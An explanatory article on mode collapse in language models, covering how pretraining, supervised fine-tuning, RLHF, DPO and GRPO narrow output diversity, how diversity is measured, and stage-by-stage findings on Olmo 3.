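# Mode collapse in generative models: why training narrows outputs and how to preserve diversity

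## Modes, sampling and the stages of training

Mode collapse is the concentration of a generative model's outputs on a few of the many good answers available. A generative model is a program that learns from examples to produce new text, images or other data. The problem is easiest to see when someone gives the model the same open-ended request several times. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of repetition in chatbots. Its opening figure shows five answers to the request "Tell me a joke about coffee", all with the same joke about coffee filing a police report because it got mugged. Five answers to a request for a joke about cars all used the same pun about a fork in the road.

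The joke is an acceptable answer, but the model almost never gives any of the many others, although it can. When asked for five coffee jokes with their probabilities, it produced five different ones.

Researchers first used the term "mode collapse" for generative adversarial networks, image generators trained to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. The pseudonymous writer Janus extended the term to language models in a 2022 forum post, which Zhang and colleagues cite for the phenomenon.

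### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any prompt x it gives every possible next token a probability. A computer picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is finished. The probability of a whole answer y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

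π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The model, written π, is a probability distribution over all the answers it could give, and each answer a user reads is one sample from it.

In statistics, a mode is a peak of a distribution. For text, defining a mode as the single most probable string works poorly, because trivial rewordings count as separate strings. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a joke about drinking, the five answers were worded differently, but all were versions of the same joke about why scientists don't trust atoms at a bar. A mode of a language model is better understood as a cluster of similar outputs that has high probability under the model or in a dataset. The researcher decides how similar two outputs must be to belong to the same cluster.

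Mode collapse, which many papers call diversity collapse, is the concentration of outputs on a few modes when more were wanted. A model that always gives the same correct answer when asked who was president of the United States in 2006 has not collapsed, because the person asking wants only one answer.

One answer reveals very little about the distribution behind it, but five are already informative. If a model's most common joke had a probability of one half, five samples would all be that joke about 3% of the time. At a probability of nine tenths, this would happen about 59% of the time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes a model that produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the target distribution, which a single run could not have shown.

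The same holds for longer work. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories from ten language models with human stories from the forum r/WritingPrompts. Stories by the most advanced models came close to individual human stories, but as a collection they were more alike than the human ones. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on Gwern.net, suggests that the problem persists partly because tuning makes the default answer look better immediately, while the loss of variety shows only across many outputs.

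Narrowing can also occur across models. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) distinguishes similarity between different models from repetition within one model. In its best-known example, metaphors for time fall into two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) disputes this description after repeating the exercise with 15 newer models and 50 samples from each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and a weaver in 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket, with a long tail of rarer images. In responses shared by Jiang's team, the river's share was 90.2% and weaving's was 3.3%. Both papers report heavy concentration but disagree about what surrounds the main mode. The disagreement matters in practice because an answer that already appears occasionally needs only a higher probability,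 whereas one that never appears may have to be taught.

### Entropy and divergence

Entropy puts a number on how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y)

The sum runs over all possible outputs, or over clusters of them. With natural logarithms, a model that gives four jokes a probability of 25% each has an entropy of log 4, about 1.39. If one joke has 97% and the other three 1% each, the entropy falls to about 0.17. The exponential of the entropy is easier to interpret because it is the effective number of equally common answers, which is 4 in the even case and about 1.2 in the lopsided one. Schaeffer and colleagues report 6.23 effective metaphors over all the comparisons in their sample, but the figure is 1.86 for the 617 answers that committed to a single metaphor. Most of the difference comes from 132 answers that listed several metaphors for the user to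 choose from, and these were concentrated in five of the 15 models.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution p lies from another, q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions, KL(p ‖ q), is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, and its value can change when p and q are swapped. For a model in training π and a fixed reference model π_ref, the forward divergence KL(π_ref ‖ π) averages over the reference model's outputs, while the reverse divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) averages over the outputs of the model in training. Suppose the reference model gives two jokes 50% each, and training moves the other model to 99% and 1%. The forward divergence is then 1.61 and the reverse divergence 0.64. As the rarer joke's probability approaches zero, the forward divergence grows without limit, while the reverse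 divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69.

### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Pretraining adjusts the model on a very large body of text, most of it from the web, to raise the probability of each token given the tokens before it. This amounts to minimising the forward divergence from the text to the model, because the training loss differs from that divergence only by the entropy of the text, which training cannot change. The result, called the base model, continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model built on that base, replied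 with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

Post-training is all training after pretraining, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT uses the same loss as pretraining but different data, so the model learns to imitate chosen answers to prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern for later chatbots. Hired labelers wrote the answers in its SFT data, which covered about 13,000 prompts. Later datasets are far larger and mostly synthetic; Tülu 3 used about a million examples. Lambert says this stage mainly teaches the question-and-answer format, along with some basic skills.

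### Learning from comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Preference tuning exploits this. For each prompt the SFT model produces two or more answers, and labelers mark the one they prefer. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score r(x, y) that accounts for those choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

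P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Equal scores predict an even split among labelers, a lead of one point predicts that 73% will choose the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of two points predicts 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts for this step. It produces a scorer and does not change the language model.

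Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with prompts without answers (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model, and a frozen copy of the SFT model as the reference. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update rule raises the probability of answers with high scores. InstructGPT's update rule was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far a single update can move the model. ("Policy" is the usual word in reinforcement learning for the model in training.) Lambert notes that RLHF works on whole responses, whereas SFT works token by token, and that RLHF also shows the model what to avoid.

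A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a language model that pursues the score without restraint drifts into text on which the scores mean little. RLHF therefore subtracts a KL penalty, weighted by a number β, and maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts and over the model's own answers. A larger β holds the model closer to the reference. For a fixed prompt, the distribution that maximises this objective has a known form:

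π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the sum over all answers makes the probabilities add up to one. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) justify the penalty partly as a way of maintaining diversity and "preventing mode-collapse to single high-reward answers". The coffee joke is some reason to doubt that the penalty is enough.

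Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of that paper, starts from the same optimum and rearranges it. The reward of an answer equals β · log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. Because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, that quantity cancels, and the language model can learn from the comparisons directly. With y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one, the loss for each pair is

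−log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. DPO takes in a fixed set of labelled pairs and a reference model. It needs no separate reward model and no fresh answers during training. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the model currently puts in the wrong order.

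### Learning from a checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as arithmetic problems with known results or code that must pass tests. The program replaces the reward model and typically gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

A reward of 1 means little unless one knows how often the model succeeds anyway. Reinforcement learning therefore works with the advantage, which is how far an answer's reward lies above or below the average reward. PPO trains an extra network to estimate that average. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a variant of PPO, does without the extra network. It samples a group of G answers to one prompt and compares each with the rest. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026)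 gives the formula as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two answers in a group of eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, and the update makes tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less probable. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, which removes the incentive to push a token's probability beyond a set ratio to its old value. The standard version also keeps a KL penalty. *OR Else* (2026) observes that the learning signal from a group depends on its size and on how varied its rewards are. When all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the comparison provides no signal.

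Developers combine these stages in different ways. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of openly documented models, describes SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. According to Lambert's summary, DeepSeek-R1 was trained first with SFT on reasoning examples, then with large-scale RLVR, then with SFT again on about 800,000 samples, and finally with reinforcement learning on a mixture of checked and preference rewards. Several developers in 2026 train a set of specialist models and then distil them into one by training a single student on the specialists' judgements of its own answers. Any of several steps may therefore have narrowed a chatbot's outputs, and outsiders can trace the cause only if the developer releases the intermediate versions, as Tülu 3's developers did.

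### Overfitting and model collapse

Mode collapse is a different problem from overfitting, though the two are easy to confuse. An overfitted model has learned details of its training examples that do not carry over to new data, but it may still reproduce the full variety of those examples. A collapsed model reproduces a few patterns well and leaves out much of the rest, so in severe cases it has, in one respect, memorised too little of its training set.

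Model collapse, a separate problem from mode collapse, is the degradation that occurs when developers repeatedly train new models on the outputs of earlier ones. Rare material disappears first. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a thousand outputs, and a successor that learns only from that sample has no example of it. Over many generations, the models can lose most of their variety and much of their quality, though mixing the synthetic text with accumulated human text can prevent this. Mode collapse in post-training can arise even when people wrote every example and made every comparison. Each problem can still make the other worse. According to *Generative AI mode collapse*, so much text from ChatGPT now circulates online that even models without preference tuning imitate its narrow style.

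## How output diversity is measured

Most evaluations score each answer separately and then average the scores, which can't reveal mode collapse. If a model replaces eight different good answers with eight copies of the best one, the average goes up. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites work by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation windows while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5.

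Researchers measure diversity by drawing several answers to the same prompt and comparing them. The measures vary in which differences between answers they count and in whether they include wrong answers.

### Counting strategies

Suppose a model gives eight answers to a programming problem and all eight are correct. Six use strategy A and two use strategy B. With shares of 0.75 and 0.25, the entropy is

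−(0.75 log 0.75 + 0.25 log 0.25) ≈ 0.56

and its exponential, the effective number of modes, is about 1.75.

The chance that two answers differ is easier to picture. Eight answers form 28 pairs, and 6 × 2 = 12 of those pairs combine an A with a B, so the chance is 12/28, or about 0.43. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, define the same idea for the model's whole distribution and call it pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD):

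PCMD = 1 − Σ q_c²

Here q_c is the share of correct answers that belong to mode c. Shares of 0.75 and 0.25 give 0.375. This is slightly below 12/28 because the formula describes two independent draws, which can pick the same answer twice, while the count of pairs never pairs an answer with itself. For m equally common modes, PCMD is 1 − 1/m.

Many papers on training report the entropy of the next token, averaged over all positions in the answer. This is easy to record, but it can rise when a model divides its probability more evenly between "so" and "therefore", even if the model uses no new strategies. It also does not distinguish good answers from bad ones. In tests on mathematics problems, *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) found that methods based on entropy did not reliably increase variety among correct solutions and sometimes reduced it.

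### What pass@k leaves out

The most widely used measure for reasoning models is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Given n samples of which c are correct, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In the example every answer is correct, so pass@2 is 1. It would also be 1 if all eight answers used strategy A. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, and nothing in that expression depends on how the correct answers differ.

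Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) show in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* that models with similar pass@k scores can differ in output diversity. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic, either with GRPO or by fine-tuning it on its own shortest correct answers. Over three runs of each method, GRPO reduced the number of different final answers per problem by 1.30 on average, while fine-tuning raised it by 0.56. Yet pass@8 ended at 0.914 for GRPO and 0.910 for fine-tuning, and pass@32 at 0.969 and 0.972, respectively. The experiment could have missed real differences of 0.02 to 0.03 in these scores, but diversity fell in every GRPO run and rose in every fine-tuning run.

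Some researchers nevertheless use pass@k as a stand-in for diversity, and *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) calls it a more direct proxy than entropy. If training removes the only strategy that works on a hard problem, p drops towards zero and pass@k drops with it, even at large k. A fall in pass@k can therefore indicate lost strategies, but a steady pass@k is weak evidence that the model has kept them.

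Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026), in *ELITEREPLAY*, instead count the distinct correct strategies expected among k samples:

U@k = Σ_s [1 − C(n − c_s, k) / C(n, k)]

where c_s is the number of correct samples that use strategy s. In the example, a random pair includes strategy A with probability 1 − 1/28 and strategy B with probability 1 − 15/28. The sum is 40/28, so U@2 is about 1.43. The table compares this model with one that uses only A and one that divides its answers evenly.

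| Measure | Six A, two B | Eight A | Four A, four B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.56 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Effective number of modes | 1.75 | 1 | 2 |
| Chance that two answers differ | 0.43 | 0 | 0.57 |
| pass@2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| U@2 | 1.43 | 1 | 1.57 |

In one comparison by Moussa and colleagues, two trained models had nearly equal pass@128 but 9.1 and 6.2 correct strategies per question.

U@k rises with accuracy, a weakness that d'Aliberti and colleagues point out in an equivalent count. If six of 16 samples are correct with strategy A, two are correct with strategy B and eight are wrong, U@2 is 0.87. If 12 of 16 are correct after training, all with A, U@2 rises to 0.95 even though B has disappeared. PCMD avoids this problem by considering only correct answers, and in this example it falls to zero.

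Effective diversity combines correctness and difference in one number. It is the average, over all pairs of samples, of

r_i · r_j · (1 − sim(y_i, y_j))

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and sim is a similarity between 0 and 1. A pair contributes only if both answers are correct and they differ. This suits a user who wants several usable options, but higher accuracy can conceal narrowing here too. If accuracy doubles from 50% to 100% while the shares of two wholly dissimilar strategies move from 50/50 to 90/10, effective diversity rises from 0.125 to 0.18, and PCMD falls from 0.5 to 0.18. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) reports this pattern in real models. Preference tuning raised effective semantic diversity because more outputs were valid, although the valid outputs generally contained more duplicates in meaning than those of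 models tuned only by SFT.

Strategy retention compares a trained model with its base model. For each question on which the base model produced at least two correct strategies, it is the fraction of those strategies that the trained model also produces:

retention = |S_trained ∩ S_base| / |S_base|

If the base model used strategies A and B and the trained model uses only A, retention is one half. A new strategy C does not raise the score, and a strategy seen once counts as much as one seen a hundred times. The score also depends on chance. A strategy with a probability of 1% has only a 72% chance of appearing in 128 samples, so even a second set of samples from the base model would usually fall short of full retention.

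### Comparing texts without a list of strategies

All these counts need a rule that assigns answers to strategies. Moussa and colleagues base theirs on the parsed structure of database queries. In ModeBench, a benchmark by d'Aliberti and colleagues, the program that checks an answer also returns its mode. These rules are exact but work only for tasks with formal answers. For stories, summaries and advice, researchers have to compare the texts directly.

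An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and a simple measure of variety is the share of n-grams that are distinct. Longer texts repeat more n-grams by chance, so expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) corrects for length. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, write it as

EAD_n = U / (V · [1 − ((V − 1) / V)^T])

where U is the number of distinct n-grams among T in total and V is the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the number of distinct items one would expect from T random draws among V equally likely ones. Karouzos and colleagues average the result over n from 1 to 5. EAD measures wording only, and wording can diverge from meaning: on story prompts, one tuned model in their study had an EAD of 0.80 against the base model's 0.23, while its diversity of meaning was 0.20 against 0.54.

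The figures for meaning come from embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The usual measure is the mean distance between the K answers:

D = 1 − [2 / (K(K − 1))] · Σ_{i<j} cos(e_i, e_j)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, so D is near zero when all the answers mean nearly the same thing. Because D is an average, it doesn't show how the answers are arranged. If eight answers form two groups of four identical texts, with a distance of 0.49 between the groups, the mean distance is 0.28. Eight different answers, each 0.28 from every other, have the same mean.

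The Vendi Score separates these cases. As *The Vendi Score* (2022) defines it, one builds a matrix of similarities between the n answers, divides it by n, finds its eigenvalues λ_i and computes

VS = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i)

The Vendi Score uses the eigenvalues in place of mode shares. The two groups of four score 1.75, and the eight different answers score 2.81. If answers within a strategy are identical and the strategies have nothing in common, the score equals the effective number of modes, which is 1.75 in the example of six A and two B. If A and B have a similarity of 0.8, it falls to 1.30. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends it to a family of scores based on Hill numbers, which ecologists use to count species. Each Hill number has an order that determines how much weight rare species get. If A and B have no similarity, the example scores 2, 1.75 and 1.6 at orders 0, 1 and 2, so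 effective numbers from two papers are comparable only if both papers use the same order.

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 diversity measures on collections of 10,000 items whose diversity they controlled. They varied the number of categories (variety), how evenly items were spread across them (balance) and how far apart the categories were (disparity), then checked whether each measure ranked the collections correctly. On Wikipedia sentences, the best measure, Graph Entropy, reached a mean rank correlation of 0.88, and the Vendi Score reached 0.77. Mean pairwise distance did worse, and Su and colleagues advise against it. Tests for mode collapse typically use only 8 or 16 answers, so the measures may not rank in exactly the same order there.

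Diversity scores also depend on the embedding model. In the same tests, mean pairwise distance responded weakly to balance with one embedding model and strongly with another. An embedding trained to represent style could not detect differences in topic at all. Because embeddings can place two versions of one idea some distance apart, a collection's distance score can stay the same even after its ideas become less varied. Reporting both mean distance and the Vendi Score does little to guard against these problems if both use the same embedding, a limitation Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge in their own results.

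Natural language inference (NLI) diversity measures logical disagreement between answers. It uses a classifier that estimates whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of answers, the similarity s_ij is the probability of entailment minus that of contradiction, averaged over both directions, and NLI diversity is 1 minus the mean of s_ij. It is near 0 when the answers imply one another, near 1 when they are logically unrelated and above 1 when contradictions dominate. The measure can detect opposing views written in similar language, but it doesn't distinguish a range of defensible opinions from inconsistency. Because the classifier works on single sentences, Karouzos and colleagues compared the first sentence of one answer with the first of another, the second with the second, and so on, which is a rough way to compare essays. They left out code because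 entailment has no clear meaning for it.

### Removing errors and losing good answers

Diversity can fall because a model stops making varied mistakes. To distinguish this from a loss of variety among correct outputs, researchers can measure diversity across all the samples and then across only the correct ones.

Suppose a base model gives 16 answers, of which six are correct using strategy A, two are correct using strategy B, and eight are wrong in eight different ways. Two randomly chosen answers differ with probability 0.87. After training, one model gives 12 correct answers using A and four using B. The probability falls to 0.40 across all answers but only from 0.43 to 0.40 among correct ones, so nearly all of the overall fall comes from removing wrong answers. A second trained model gives 16 correct answers, all using A. Both probabilities fall to zero, and the user no longer sees strategy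 B.

Karouzos and colleagues make this comparison using mean embedding distance, written D_a for all outputs and D_c for correct outputs. The share of the fall in D_a that also appeared in D_c ranged from less than 10% on one coding benchmark to 83% on a test of following precise instructions. Calculating D_c requires at least two correct answers to a prompt. A weak base model may meet that condition only on easy prompts, while a trained model may meet it on nearly all prompts, so a fair comparison uses only prompts on which both models meet it.

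The experiment by Rath and colleagues shows why this check is useful. Arithmetic problems have one correct final answer, so counting different final answers mostly counts errors, and models trained with GRPO made fewer errors than those trained with the other method. When the researchers compared equal numbers of wrong answers, the gap in variety between the two methods shrank to between 2% and 3%. But among correct solutions, those from GRPO-trained models had 15% fewer distinct three-word sequences, and 14% fewer after the researchers cut all solutions to the same length. This comparison measures wording and uses two runs of each method, so it supports some narrowing of correct solutions but doesn't show that whole strategies vanished.

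### Temperature and the number of samples

Sampling settings can mimic or hide a change in the model. Sampling at temperature T makes each token's probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is its probability at a temperature of 1. At 0.6, a 75/25 choice between two tokens becomes 86/14. A comparison of two models should therefore use the same settings for both, or better, a range of settings. Karouzos and colleagues sampled all models at 0.6, although the base model's developers recommend 1.0. The base model's embedding distance was 11% lower at their settings than at the recommended ones, far less than the 62% loss they measured after one kind of SFT.

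Raising the temperature of a tuned model may restore some variety. Yue and colleagues, cited by Rath and colleagues, raised the temperature of a reinforcement-trained model until its entropy matched its base model's. This narrowed the gap in pass@k between the two models but did not close it.

Sample size affects each measure differently. Eight answers can show at most eight effective modes, and U@k usually grows with k. Pairwise measures vary less with sample size. For the small models that d'Aliberti and colleagues tested, going from 8 samples to 32 changed PCMD by at most 0.010. Estimates from a single prompt are still noisy. A model with a true 75/25 split between two answers has a 10% chance of giving eight identical answers, so researchers average over many prompts.

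More samples also help distinguish a rare mode from one that is practically absent. d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 512 answers per problem from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July 2026. On Python problems with several hundred valid outputs on average, the model produced between one and four of them. The same model solves nearly every problem in ModeBench within eight attempts, so pass@8 does not reveal this concentration.

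### How much diversity is right

None of these measures says what score a model ought to have. That depends on the target, and researchers use at least three.

Sometimes the target is a known distribution. A model asked to simulate a fair coin should give heads half the time, and a model simulating survey respondents should reproduce the spread of their answers. The natural measure is the model's divergence from the target. A model with a 75/25 split has a forward KL divergence of 0.14 from an even target and of zero from a 75/25 target. More entropy is an improvement only if it brings the model closer to the target. On contested questions, which answers the model gives matters as well as their spread, since a model can score well on diversity while leaving out a viewpoint. Karouzos and colleagues call the coverage of viewpoints representational diversity, and none of their four measures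 captures it.

Another target is equal coverage of all good answers. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* aims at this and measures the share of each correct solution's mathematical expressions that do not appear in the others. Equal coverage makes sense when a user wants options or when a search program will test many candidates. But it also gives an awkward solution the same weight as an elegant one, and the result changes if someone splits one strategy into two. d'Aliberti and colleagues caution that more modes are not inherently better, because a solution that passes the checker may still be risky or expensive to carry out.

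The third target is whatever the base model could already do. Retention measures whether the base model's strategies survive training, while a divergence from the base model also measures whether their proportions do. This target doesn't require a list of all good answers, but it inherits the base model's habits and omissions. When d'Aliberti and colleagues used a KL penalty to hold a small model near its starting point, the starting model's variety limited how diverse the trained model could be. When they instead rehearsed every correct solution found in training equally often, diversity was limited to the solutions that sampling had discovered.

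Equal coverage and fidelity to the base distribution can conflict. Suppose a base model uses approach A for 90% of its correct answers and approach B for 10%. A method that shifts the split to 50/50 makes coverage equal but moves the model away from its base distribution. Retention stays at 100% because the model still uses both approaches.

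## Which training stages remove diversity

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, 2022) compares OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a model tuned to follow instructions. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave very similar replies each time, saying that the question has no single answer. Davinci's replies varied much more. Text-davinci-002 also often assigned a probability above 99% to one option for the next token.

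Janus also asked both models for a random integer between 0 and 100. A fair draw would give each number a probability of about 1%. Davinci was fairly close to uniform, though slightly biased towards 42, while text-davinci-002 was strongly biased towards 97. Changing the prompt often changed its most likely number, but that number usually still had a probability between 10% and 70%.

Raising the sampling temperature to 1.4 hardly changed the replies about bugs, and at 1.9 they broke down into nonsense before they moved away from the stock answer. Janus then edited the reply partway through and let the model continue. Most continuations drifted back to the same conclusion, sometimes word for word.

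Janus blamed RLHF, but later learned that OpenAI had not used it for text-davinci-002. OpenAI had fine-tuned that model on highly rated samples, according to a second Conjecture post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. The post repeated the tests on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The preference for 97 disappeared, and the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than the tuned models' across four prompts. In another of Janus's examples, text-davinci-002 kept ending a comic story early by having the narrator walk out. The base model, davinci, also had the narrator leave in six of its first ten attempts when sampled at a low temperature.

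This reply measured the entropy of a single token, and a commenter objected that a model can vary its wording and still end every story in the same place. Commenters also pointed out that both tuned models descended from code-davinci-002 rather than davinci, so Janus's comparison with davinci had mixed the effect of tuning with a difference between base models. After OpenAI published its GPT-4 report, the post's author added that the report showed lower entropy in a model trained with RLHF.

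The random-number result held up in later models. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked for a single integer between 0 and 10 and found that base models chose much more evenly than the tuned models built on them. When the tuned models wrote a sequence of numbers, the overall frequencies evened out, but the models rarely repeated a number. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers would all differ only about once in 650 tries.

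### Supervised fine-tuning against RLHF

To find out which stage removes diversity, researchers need versions of one model from before and after each stage. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) trained their own for *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They used SFT on about 120,000 Reddit posts and summaries to teach Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarise posts. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons and ran PPO against it. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from the SFT model and 16 from the RLHF model at a temperature of 1.

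The RLHF model's summaries of a given post varied much less in wording and were much closer together in embedding space. NLI diversity, which measures logical disagreement, was about the same for both models. Kirk and colleagues also measured diversity across posts, using one summary of each. The RLHF model again scored lower on some measures, but the gap was much smaller. They took this as evidence that RLHF makes answers more similar in style even when the prompts differ.

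In best-of-16 sampling, the SFT model generates 16 summaries and the reward model selects the one with the highest score, so the language model never changes. Summaries of different posts selected this way were at least about as varied as ordinary SFT summaries, both in wording and by embedding distance. Selection by the reward model therefore can't by itself explain why RLHF summaries of different posts resembled one another, which makes reinforcement learning the more likely cause.

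In these experiments, a larger KL penalty reduced both the quality of the summaries and their diversity for a given post.

The finding is narrower than the claim that RLHF causes mode collapse. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in diversity when they tested models trained to follow general instructions. They suspected that measures designed for short texts had failed on longer answers. They also used the SFT model as the baseline for diversity, so their results don't show how much SFT had already reduced the base model's diversity.

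In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) measured the spread of a model's next-token predictions separately from the variety of the texts it produced, at each step of a controlled tuning pipeline. SFT and reward-based tuning affected the two differently, so a stage can look harmless on one measure and damaging on the other.

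Other groups reached different conclusions. In a review of this work, Karouzos and colleagues note that one study of storytelling found the largest loss at DPO, while another, on reasoning, attributed the loss to SFT. Those studies used different tasks and training data, and none separated the effect of the data from that of the method.

### Olmo 3 at each stage

Karouzos and colleagues studied this problem using Olmo 3, whose developers released the model after every training stage, along with the training data. The researchers tested 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summarising, coding, mathematics, stories and contested questions. They drew 16 answers per prompt, with about 500 prompts for most tasks.

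One of the 13 is the base model, and the others belong to three lineages. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million worked examples from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models answer directly, and their SFT data came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Both lineages then went through DPO and RLVR. The third lineage consists of six RL-Zero models, which developers trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO.

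The table gives the change in mean embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's level and averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The −38 in the Instruct row is the net change from the base model after two rounds of SFT. The Instruct model's SFT stage started from the Think model after its own SFT, when it had 38% of the base model's diversity. The second round used broader data and raised diversity from 38% to 62%. The successive changes for the Instruct model were therefore −62, +24, −23 and −5 percentage points.

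DPO removed 23 of the 62 points that the Instruct model had left, more than a third, but only 4 of the Think model's 38, about a tenth. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how alike each model's answers were after SFT. When a model's answers are already alike, the preferred and rejected answers in a pair are both close to what it would write anyway, so DPO has little to push apart. This is plausible, but the preference data also differed. The Instruct pairs included conversations of several turns and choices made by a GPT judge. Training one lineage's model on the other's pairs would have separated the two explanations, but no run did this.

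The effect of reinforcement learning (RL) on diversity varies widely between tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the RL stage of the Instruct lineage removed 37% of the base model's diversity, compared with an average of 5% across tasks. In the Think lineage, RL slightly increased diversity on most tasks.

The RL-Zero models improved very little, so they are weak evidence that reinforcement learning without SFT and DPO is nearly harmless to diversity. They answered between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems correctly, against 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. An AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time, but preferred those of the final Think and Instruct models more than 97% of the time. A model that has changed so little can be expected to keep most of its variety. The type of reward also mattered. The RL-Zero model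 rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, while those rewarded for code that passed tests kept 88%.

The base model gave about 3.4 effectively different answers out of 16, as measured by the Vendi Score, and the final Think and Instruct models gave about 1.8. On GSM8K, the score fell to 1.3. Story prompts started with the most variety, and their score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Distinct-n-gram scores stayed level or rose, so the answers became less varied in meaning but not in wording.

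Some of the largest losses of diversity were on contested questions. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and disputed topics, the Think lineage lost 78% of its diversity of meaning. Its answers still contradicted one another more often than they agreed on the NLI measure, while the Instruct model's answers did not. However, these contradictions may reflect inconsistency rather than a real range of views.

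#### How much of the loss was errors

Narrowing among correct answers accounted for 57% to 64% of the diversity loss in mathematics and 38% on one set of programming problems. The rest came from removing mistakes. Embedding distance may understate the narrowing for code. Karouzos and colleagues compared the parsed structure of correct programs and found the Think model's solutions much more uniform than they had appeared in text embeddings.

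The narrowing makes repeated sampling less useful. In majority voting, a program draws 16 answers and returns the most common one. This raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points and the Think model's by only 0.4. Much of that gap arises because the Think model was already right 93% of the time. But of two models with about 49% accuracy on algebra problems, voting added 15 points for the one whose correct answers were twice as diverse and 7 points for the other. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate because the most common answer was often the misconception.

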